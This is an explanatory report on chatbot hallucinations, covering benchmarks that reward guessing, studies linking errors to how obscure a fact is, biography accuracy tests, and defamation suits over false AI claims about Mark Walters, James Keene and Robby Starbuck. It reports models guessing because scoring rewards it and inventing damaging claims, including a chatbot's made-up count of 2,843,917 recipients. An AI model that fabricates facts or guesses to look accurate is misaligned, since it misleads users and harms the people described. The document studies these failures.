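Post-training has reduced hallucinations substantially since the early chatbots. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would reduce them further if the most influential tests didn't reward guessing. When a test counts only correct answers, guessing a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has no chance.

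One paper examined ten influential benchmarks, using leaderboards from mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an unhelpful abstention could score 3 or 4 out of 10 under the grading instructions, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

They also compared two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

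| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that abstaining earns nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the ordinary instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, although about nine in ten of its additional answers were wrong.

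A February 2026 study tested a simple precaution on four larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the study's published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
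| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude and by about two-thirds for the others. It also removed some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the version without the check.

These results show that the incentive exists, but they don't measure how much of a chatbot's guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to measure. The incentive has probably weakened now that tests such as AA-Omniscience penalise wrong answers.

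### Measuring the effect of prevalence

If the statistical argument is right, models should make more errors as facts become rarer. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models who wrote particular academic papers. The task resembles legal citation, since a paper's authors, like a decision's volume and page number, can't be deduced from its contents.

Leading AI companies don't disclose their training text, so the researchers used a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appeared there. They checked this measure on 6,048 papers. Highly cited papers generally had more Google results and appeared more often in two large open collections of training text, while papers with up to four citations were almost absent from both collections.

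The researchers first cleaned the Google figures by removing the highest fifth at each citation level. H. White's paper "Is this tragic or comic", for example, had no citations but 49.3 million search results, because its short title matched many unrelated pages.

The main experiment used 9,108 papers in eight scientific fields, spread over 13 citation levels. These were drawn from 1.92 million English-language papers with consistent details, which had been filtered from about ten million randomly selected records. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given each paper's title and publication year and told to list its authors from memory. The instructions included no option to abstain.

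Software compared each answer with the real author list. The researchers mainly measured error as the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of different names across both lists. For example, if four people wrote a paper and the model names two of them plus two people who did not, the lists contain six different names. Two are invented and two are missing, so the error rate is 4/6, or 67%.

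All three models had average error rates above 98% for papers with two or fewer citations. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the rate was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Papers with two or fewer citations make up 37% of the 1.92 million papers, and the median paper has seven citations.

The relationship held for every model in every field, although it was strongest in computer science and weakest in materials science. It also held after Zhong and colleagues controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and field. Each doubling of citations lowered the odds of an error by 34–36%. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many citations, would reduce an error rate of 98% to roughly 40%.

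When GPT-4o got at least one of a paper's authors right, it missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time. Prevalence may explain this difference too, because short references often give only the first author's name followed by "et al."

The invented author lists looked realistic. For example, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names, close to their 16.2% share of the author names in the dataset. The models were worse at judging how many names to give. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them invented. For papers with 11 or more authors, they gave ten names, seven of them invented.

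The models had to answer and couldn't search, so the 98% figure doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would invent authors in normal use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three models, came out in September 2025. Newer models may do better at every level of fame, but the steep difference between obscure and famous papers is likely to last longer than the rates themselves.

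### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model might fail to name a paper's authors because it never learned them or because it can't retrieve what it learned. To distinguish these explanations, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same 9,108 papers. For each paper, it had to choose the real author list from four options. The other three lists belonged to teams of the same size in the same field.

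Even for papers with no more than two citations, GPT-4o got about 84% of the questions right, or 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. When it had to write the names itself, its error rate was above 98%. The researchers conclude that most of these errors are retrieval failures. They compare them to the way people often recognise a name that they can't recall.

GPT-4o may also have associated certain names with a topic without having learned who wrote the paper. The researchers made the test harder by changing only one name in each wrong list, and GPT-4o did about as well as before. When they replaced an author with someone who had worked with the first author, its score fell but stayed far above chance. This suggests that association explains only part of the original result.

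Another surprise is that GPT-4o could recognise who wrote papers that barely appear in the open collections of training text. OpenAI's training data may include more academic databases, and the searches of the open collections probably missed some mentions, since small differences in punctuation or capitalisation could prevent a match. Until someone repeats the test on a model with fully public training data, it will be hard to say how much of the obscure material the model had seen.

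The gap between recognition and recall fits Kalai and colleagues' claim that writing a valid answer is harder than judging one. It may also explain why models invent references even when the real ones appear many times in their training text. But recognition is of limited use to someone who asks an open question, because that person doesn't know the right answer and so can't offer it as an option.

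### What happens inside a model when it reads a name

A language model converts each word or piece of a word in a question into long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Researchers can record these numbers in open models and test what information they contain.

Zhong and colleagues recorded the internal states of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B at the end of the question, just before the model began its answer. A simple statistical formula applied to those states accounted for 61.5% of the variation in how often papers had been cited (on a logarithmic scale) for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. A formula that used only the words of the title accounted for 13%, and one based on details such as field, year and number of authors accounted for about 4%. The internal states therefore seem to reflect how well known a paper is, and not merely whether its title sounds important.

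This signal also appears to affect the answers. The models had much lower error rates on papers that their internal state marked as more prevalent. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the models made more mistakes on papers they had previously got right, and equally large changes in random directions had a smaller effect. The researchers estimate that the signal accounts for 67% of the link between citations and errors in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. The closed models in the main experiment may work differently.

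Earlier research found similar signals for names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, published in November 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal states into simpler components. Some components became active when the model processed the name of an athlete, film, city or song it could recall facts about. Others became active for names it did not recognise.

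Ferrando and colleagues adjusted these components and made the chat version of the model refuse questions about familiar names. They also made it invent details about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the components in the version that had undergone only pretraining. This suggests that the model could already recognise names before post-training, which then connected that existing signal to the decision to answer or decline.

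*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, components that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default. A familiar name activates other components that suppress this response, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the "can't answer" components stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the components for familiar names, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

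The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" response, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. A model may therefore be more likely to invent details about someone moderately well known than about someone it doesn't recognize at all.

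Two teams studied different models, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both found that recognising a name can stop a model from refusing to answer. This makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to one model. However, both models date from 2024, and Anthropic's method reveals only part of what happens inside a model.

### Obscure things and things that don't exist

If familiarity stops models from refusing, they should refuse more often when a name is made up than when it is real but obscure. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a side experiment to its larger test of chatbots.

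The researchers wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Two groups were about real but obscure items: artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Another two used the same templates for artworks and papers they had invented. The other three covered extremely obscure or fabricated facts from geography, history and science.

One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a made-up work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. For both art and research, the models hallucinated more often on the real items and abstained more often on the made-up ones.

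Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up item leaves no consistent trace in a model's training text, while an obscure real one often leaves a few. Those traces may be enough to make an answer seem possible but too weak to supply the right one. This agrees with the work on name recognition, although Fan and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states.

Reasoning before answering affected models differently. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning. Fan and colleagues think effective reasoning may help a model notice the limits of its knowledge, but reasoning alone evidently doesn't guarantee this.

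The experiment was small, and it didn't include court decisions or private individuals. Invented titles may also sound artificial, which could make them easier for a model to reject. A fake citation with common surnames and a plausible court could be harder to detect than "Fragments of the Lost Meridian".

These questions also differ from what Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*. Fan and colleagues gave the model a specific title, so an unfamiliar name could trigger a refusal. Schwartz asked for cases that supported an argument. Such a request contains no unfamiliar case name, and its topic, such as airline liability, may be very familiar. The model has to supply the name itself, and it has already started answering by the time an invented name appears.

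How often a detail appears online may also help explain why chatbots misrepresent real decisions. In HalluHard's main test, models more often made unsupported claims about a source than cited a source that didn't exist. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its finer details usually appear only in the full text. Court decisions have the same imbalance. Hundreds of later opinions may repeat a decision's name and reporter citation, often for a single point of law, while the rest of its reasoning appears only in copies of the decision.

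## How often do chatbots get real people wrong?

Chatbots make far fewer mistakes about people with Wikipedia pages than they did in 2023, when about 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies failed a check against Wikipedia. In August 2025, an AI grader marked about 4% of the claims in GPT-5's biographies as false, though by a different standard. Error rates are higher for people with less written about them. When a chatbot writes scenes from someone's life, almost none of the scenes match the person's records.

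### Biographies of people on Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed *FActScore*, a way of grading biographies that several later tests have borrowed. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, for a biography of each. Freelancers split the answers into single-fact claims, starting from a draft by InstructGPT. Other freelancers compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in the biographies it didn't decline to write.

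ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit for measuring accuracy.

The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| System | Declined to answer | Claims per biography | Supported (FActScore) | Unsupported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
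| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 35 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 41 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

Subtracting a FActScore from 100% overstates how often a system was wrong. For PerplexityAI, the result is 28.5%, but more than half of that is irrelevant material, much of which the system copied from its search results.

Not every unsupported claim was false either. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been a league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. Another seven were claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia itself, and three were mistakes by the people checking.

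The chatbots scored much lower on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in large collections of training text to 16% for those who appear least often. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search and everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page.

Accuracy also declined over the course of a biography. The opening usually gives the person's nationality and profession, which appear in many texts, while later sentences give details that appear in few. An early mistake can also lead to others. A test that asks only for short answers will miss these later errors.

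In an automatic version of the test covering 500 other people, GPT-4 was about as accurate per claim as ChatGPT. But GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37, so its biographies would have contained more false claims. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong baseball award counts as much as an invented conviction.

### What later models score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reuses the FActScore requests but grades the answers differently. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed the claims in each biography, checked them against the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reported these shares of false claims when the models answered from memory:

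| Model | False claims in biographies |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% |
| o3 | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% |

As OpenAI emphasised, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, but o3 was an unusually weak predecessor on this test. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, already had an error rate of 5.6%, and its direct replacement, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse. When the models could browse the web, OpenAI found error rates of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, 5.7% for o3 and 5.1% for o4-mini.

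Some of the drop in errors from 42% to 4% in two years comes from a change in method. The 2023 checkers looked only at Wikipedia and counted any claim they couldn't find there as an error. OpenAI's judge could use the whole web and counted a claim as an error only if it was false, not merely unsupported. Nobody seems to have run the 2023 ChatGPT through the 2025 procedure to find out how much of the drop this explains.

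The judge's mistakes also matter more when the rate is this low. In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI compared a model judge with human graders, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge was better than the graders at finding real errors. This makes missed errors less of a worry, but the true rate could still be 3% or 5% when the measured rate is 3.7%.

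Even at an error rate of 3.7%, a biography with 60 claims, about as many as GPT-4's had in 2023, would contain about two false ones on average. That rate is also only for biographies of notable people.

### PersonQA

OpenAI also has PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI (2025) published the best-known results on 16 April 2025 in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

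The published rates of right and wrong answers both appear to be shares of all questions, although the card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. Shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, but o1's rates add up to only 63%, with abstentions presumably making up most of the rest. If the rates are shares of all questions, the last two columns below follow from the published figures. The August results come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two smaller models that anyone can download.

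| Model | Reported | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 30% | 49% | 21% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 16% | 53% | 31% | 77% |

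OpenAI's o3 model was both right and wrong more often than o1 because it answered more questions. Out of 100 questions, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gives the same explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall, but says it needs more research to understand why.

o3 was also wrong in a larger share of the answers it gave, so answering more questions doesn't fully explain its additional errors. This would be expected if o1 mostly declined the questions it was least likely to get right. o1 has a slightly higher net score than o3, 31 against 26, while o4-mini scores −12. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models know less about the world.

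The two results for o4-mini show why it is risky to compare figures from different documents. Between April and August, its accuracy stayed at 36%, but its rate of wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points. OpenAI ran the August tests without browsing. It also notes in its system cards that it tests the latest versions of models already in use, so their scores can change after launch.

Outsiders can't examine PersonQA's questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in April that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details about the test. Readers therefore can't tell how famous the people are, or whether a typical question is about a birthday or a criminal record.

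The August 2025 results for the gpt-oss models seem to be among the last PersonQA results that OpenAI published. Two days later, the GPT-5 card tested for hallucinations using biographies, ChatGPT conversations and general factual questions, but not PersonQA. The hallucination tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and in the GPT-6 Astra card don't single out questions about people, so the 33% and 48% can't be used as rates for OpenAI's current models.

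### People without a Wikipedia page

Users also ask about people whom Wikipedia doesn't cover. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,919 names of people, places, companies, products and other things from one million real chatbot conversations. About half had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each name, which produced 118,785 answers. Software split the answers into atomic claims, as in FActScore, and checked them against web pages found by searching Google for each name.

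The models consistently made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page, as the link between prevalence and errors would predict. They also did badly on people. Among the five largest topics, 13 of the 15 models had their worst scores there. These are the shares of unsupported claims for five of the models:

| Model | Claims about people | Claims about places | Questions answered, all topics |
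|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.6% | 7.2% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.0% | 95% |
| Llama-3-70B | 18.5% | 10.4% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.9% | 7.8% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 15.3% | 99% |

The two exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Haiku declined to answer more often than any other model, and the score ignores questions that a model declines. If it mostly declined to describe obscure people, the biographies it did write were the easier ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, under which a response fails if it contains any unsupported claim or the model declines to answer. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first on that measure.

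Web search helped only slightly. When the researchers switched it off in four models that normally use it, three made more errors and the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, made fewer. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of topics is more likely to hold today than the error rates.

Two of the researchers' choices made the test easier than real life. They removed names with more than one meaning, so the test doesn't measure the kind of confusion that harmed Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac. They also removed names when they couldn't find usable web pages for them, so the test doesn't cover people with almost no public presence.

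### One person who can check everything

A private person is often the only one who knows their whole life story, so for *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself. He is a software engineering researcher whose name will be familiar to many colleagues but few other people. His abstract, dated February 2026, mentions 29 models, but the results table lists 33, which he queried between April 2025 and February 2026.

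Thirteen of the 33 models made no false statements, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The median was two. Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models, made at least ten.

Most of the errors were plausible for an academic. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and placed it at Bordeaux or Lille instead of Rennes. Three models incorrectly listed a grant from the European Research Council. Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, which he said was wrong.

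An outside fact-checker might have missed some of these errors. For instance, DeepSeek's V3.1 credited Monperrus with RepairThemAll, which is software by his former students. A checker who found the software on a page about his research group could easily have accepted the claim.

The test has only one subject, however, and each model wrote about him once, so small differences between models may mean very little. The results look more like chance than a trend. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, while Gemini 3 Pro made four and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

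Monperrus also counted errors per biography without dividing by the number of claims, so some models may have got a perfect score by saying very little. GPT-5 nano, which made no errors, gave the shortest answer. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long. GPT-5 referred the user to other sources for up-to-date details, which Monperrus considers good practice. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but calls it a different kind of failure, because the model gave no biography.

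Monperrus argues that his relative obscurity makes the test representative of questions about average people. This seems too optimistic, because a researcher with many publications leaves far more text online than most people do, and he knows of nobody else with his name. An unpublished person with a common name, such as David Brown, would be a much harder subject, unless the model declined to answer.

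Monperrus then gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked them to spot those statements in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them with almost no false alarms. This could save time when repeating the test on new models, but a model that works from a list of known errors can't find new ones.

### Writing a life instead of answering a question

A biography is mostly a list of facts that someone has already written down. A memoir also needs scenes showing what people said, did and felt on a particular day, and very little of that is on record.

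*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined what happens when a model has to supply such scenes. Heather Renze, an early employee of the software company Evernote, used ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 to draft a page-a-day book about her own life. Each of the 366 entries was in the first person and built a lesson around a personal anecdote. The models received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records.

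In July 2026, AI agents based on Claude compared the main scene of every entry with those records, which included two memoirs and more than 350,000 words of her published writing and talks. They reached these verdicts:

| Verdict on the day's scene | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, but no support for the scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| No connection to the records | 108 | 29.5% |
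| Contradicted | 19 | 5.2% |

The study's headline figure of 96.7% combines all the days without a confirmed scene, so it is not the share of days that were false. Renze calls it a verification-failure rate because an unrecorded conversation at Evernote may have taken place. She describes only the 5.2% as fabricated.

Some contradicted scenes involved large inventions, including children Renze doesn't have, a history of ocean sailing, and a conference speech in Antarctica. The confirmed scenes came mostly from her public career or from stories she had often told, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee.

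Since a model made these judgments, Renze had other models rate random samples of 60 days. They agreed with the original audit on whether a scene was confirmed in 95% and 98% of cases, but agreed much less on the more detailed verdicts. One of these models found contradictions on six days, compared with two in the original audit, and a later rating of 60 original entries found none. This makes the 5.2% much less certain than the 96.7%. The original audit also flagged statements about Renze's education as false, but she confirmed that they were true.

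Newer models did no better with the same instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote 60 entries, and none contained a confirmed scene. When GPT-5.4 was also given relevant excerpts from Renze's records and told to use only supported material, ten of its 60 scenes were confirmed and the other 50 (83.3%) failed.

These rates can't be compared with 3.7% of claims in a biography because they count whole days. One unsupported scene makes a day fail, even if every other sentence is true. The models also had little alternative to inventing, because the template called for a personal memory every day with no place for "I don't know", and the original models had no memories to draw on. Their output was closer to fiction than to failed recall, but it becomes a hallucination when a reader takes it as an account of what happened to Renze.

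### Differences between groups of people

The best-documented influence on how often models get a person wrong is how much has been written about that person. This could produce differences between groups even if a model treated everyone alike. If its training text contains less about women than men, or less about Nigerians than Americans, the model will tend to make more mistakes about the less-covered group. A test would have to compare equally well-known people to find out whether gender or ethnicity has an effect of its own.

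Zhong and colleagues found that the author names models invented had roughly the same ethnic mix as those on real papers. The differences across 12 ethnic categories were statistically detectable but small. This doesn't show whether models are more likely to leave out or misidentify real authors from some groups.

Such comparisons also require labels for each person's race and gender. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns how models attribute quotations to their authors, often takes gender from Wikidata, a public database, and race from the agreement of several language models. A manual check of 200 authors found two with a wrong label. That is accurate enough for published authors, but private individuals would be much harder to label because the models may have no information about them.

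The language of the question probably matters too. OpenAI tested o3 on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages, and it answered 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish but 78% in Yoruba. The gap was wider for gpt-oss-20b, which scored 81% in Spanish and 50% in Yoruba. The exam isn't about people, and its multiple-choice questions don't measure how often a model volunteers a false statement, but a model that knows less in Yoruba is likely to know less about people in that language too. HalluVerse25, a test that Monperrus describes, uses biographical sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish. Its makers had a model insert errors into true sentences, so the test doesn't measure how often chatbots make such errors unprompted.

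Politicians are somewhat easier to study because much of their work is public, but the larger tests don't report results for them separately. WildHallucinations, for example, groups former US agriculture secretary Tom Vilsack with every other person. FActScore leaves out anyone without a Wikipedia page. None of these tests gives an error rate for people who share a name with someone better known, and none covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

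## What has followed when a chatbot made false claims about a real person?

False chatbot claims have led to a musician's concert being cancelled, lawsuits in the United States, Canada and Germany, and complaints under European data protection law. No court has awarded damages in the US suits described here. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, Meta settled with a political activist, and two suits against Google had passed only their first legal test by autumn 2026.

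The cases below illustrate the kinds of harm a false claim can do and how companies respond. We can't use them to estimate how often chatbots make such claims, because a case becomes public only when somebody notices the falsehood and has the means to pursue it. Most of the people in these cases are also public figures, although chatbots make more errors about people who have been written about less.

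### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation is a false statement to others that damages someone's reputation. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams explained that a claimant in Delaware must show that a statement was defamatory and about them, that it reached a third party who would understand it that way, and that it caused injury. Lawyers call it "publication" when the statement reaches even one other person.

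US law also requires fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in 1964 in a newspaper case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

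### Would a reader take the output as fact?

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open the link he had provided and had no information from the period when the foundation filed its complaint. After several failed attempts it produced a summary anyway, which falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Tedone (2026) describes the accusation as entirely fabricated.

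Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, for several independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman recounts that Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl was also on the foundation's board, and he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

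Walters's lawyers had argued that disclaimers shouldn't protect a company that spreads falsehoods. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), they called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit has little future. But Cason also relied on what Riehl knew, so her ruling doesn't establish that a disclaimer would be enough with a less experienced user.

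A case against Google tested that question with ordinary searches. James Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he went undercover in prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was convicted, and Keene's story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allegedly described Keene as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. That description appeared in a response to the search "Jimmy Keene net worth". A response to another search, "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", described him as being in prison in Butner, North Carolina. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims. Google's software seems to have confused Keene with the man he informed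 on, much as Bing confused Jeffery Battle with a convicted namesake.

Google argued that all AI Overviews carry a warning, that they are only "starting points" for research, and that anyone could have checked the linked page. It told the court in a January 2026 brief that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches had shown no disclaimer.

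On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin refused to dismiss the claims about the life sentence. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He did not consider the alleged disclaimer because whether it appeared was a factual dispute for later. He also found *Walters* very different, because someone who looks up Keene's net worth on Google "is seeking factual information, not AI work product". He thought a link to a source makes further research seem unnecessary, so the correct Wikipedia page did not excuse the summary.

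This account of how people search is more realistic. Riehl had to ignore several warnings to get his answer, whereas Keene's friends and relatives saw a direct statement with a reference. But Durkin was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so he had to assume that Keene's factual allegations were true. The claim over a fourth statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", did not go forward.

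### Who published it, and to whom?

Search engines have traditionally had some protection from defamation claims because they direct users to pages that other people wrote. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. In a discussion for the Hoover Institution, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, because the company's own system composed it, even if the system drew on other people's pages.

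A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law in 2026, in a case about companies rather than individuals. In January, a search for a local publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme had produced an AI Overview that linked the firm to scams. The publishers formally demanded that Google stop, but it did not correct the summary. Google argued that the content was not its own. The court disagreed because the overview did more than list links, according to ASIS International.

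The court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. PPC Land reports that each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling is preliminary, as UTS (2026) notes, but it treats Google as directly responsible for the content of its summaries.

In Delaware, the dispute over publication is about who saw the output. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 false outputs from Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include accusations of rape and stalking, a criminal conviction, a shooting and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Four included the claim that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the outputs is true.

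The court's opinion doesn't include the questions that led to these outputs, which matters to Google's defence. PPC Land reported that a company spokesperson said at the time, "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". If Starbuck or people working with him produced all 22 outputs while investigating the problem, few outsiders may have seen them.

Starbuck says that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two other people asked him about accusations they had seen. He also relies on a Google chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck calls its AI unreliable but wants the court to believe it on this point.

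On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit and let the allegation stand. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, not probable, and she thought it possible that the AI tracked its users and reported the number correctly. The figure is very weak evidence, because a language model can't count its past conversations unless other software gives it the records, and it can invent a precise number. Adams noted that Starbuck may find it difficult to prove who received the statements.

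She also declined to follow *Walters* on whether the recipient must have believed the claim. Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. An investigator's disbelief, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, might therefore matter less in Delaware.

### What did the company know?

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how much care the developer took. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this.

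The same testimony helped defeat his claim of actual malice, which he had to prove because he was a public figure. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn add that he had no evidence the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that Riehl would receive a false answer. But Goldman sees a problem with judging care by industry standards, because a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard, while a smaller developer may be unable to afford to meet it.

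Starbuck and Keene argue differently, because both say they told Google about the problem and it continued. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, after Google's earlier chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist and gave arguments for executing him. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. Letters from Starbuck reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs in his suit.

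The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that continued publication after such warnings might be enough to show actual malice, if Starbuck can prove that Google's executives and lawyers knew the statements were false. Actual malice depends on what people at Google knew, not on anything the AI might "know".

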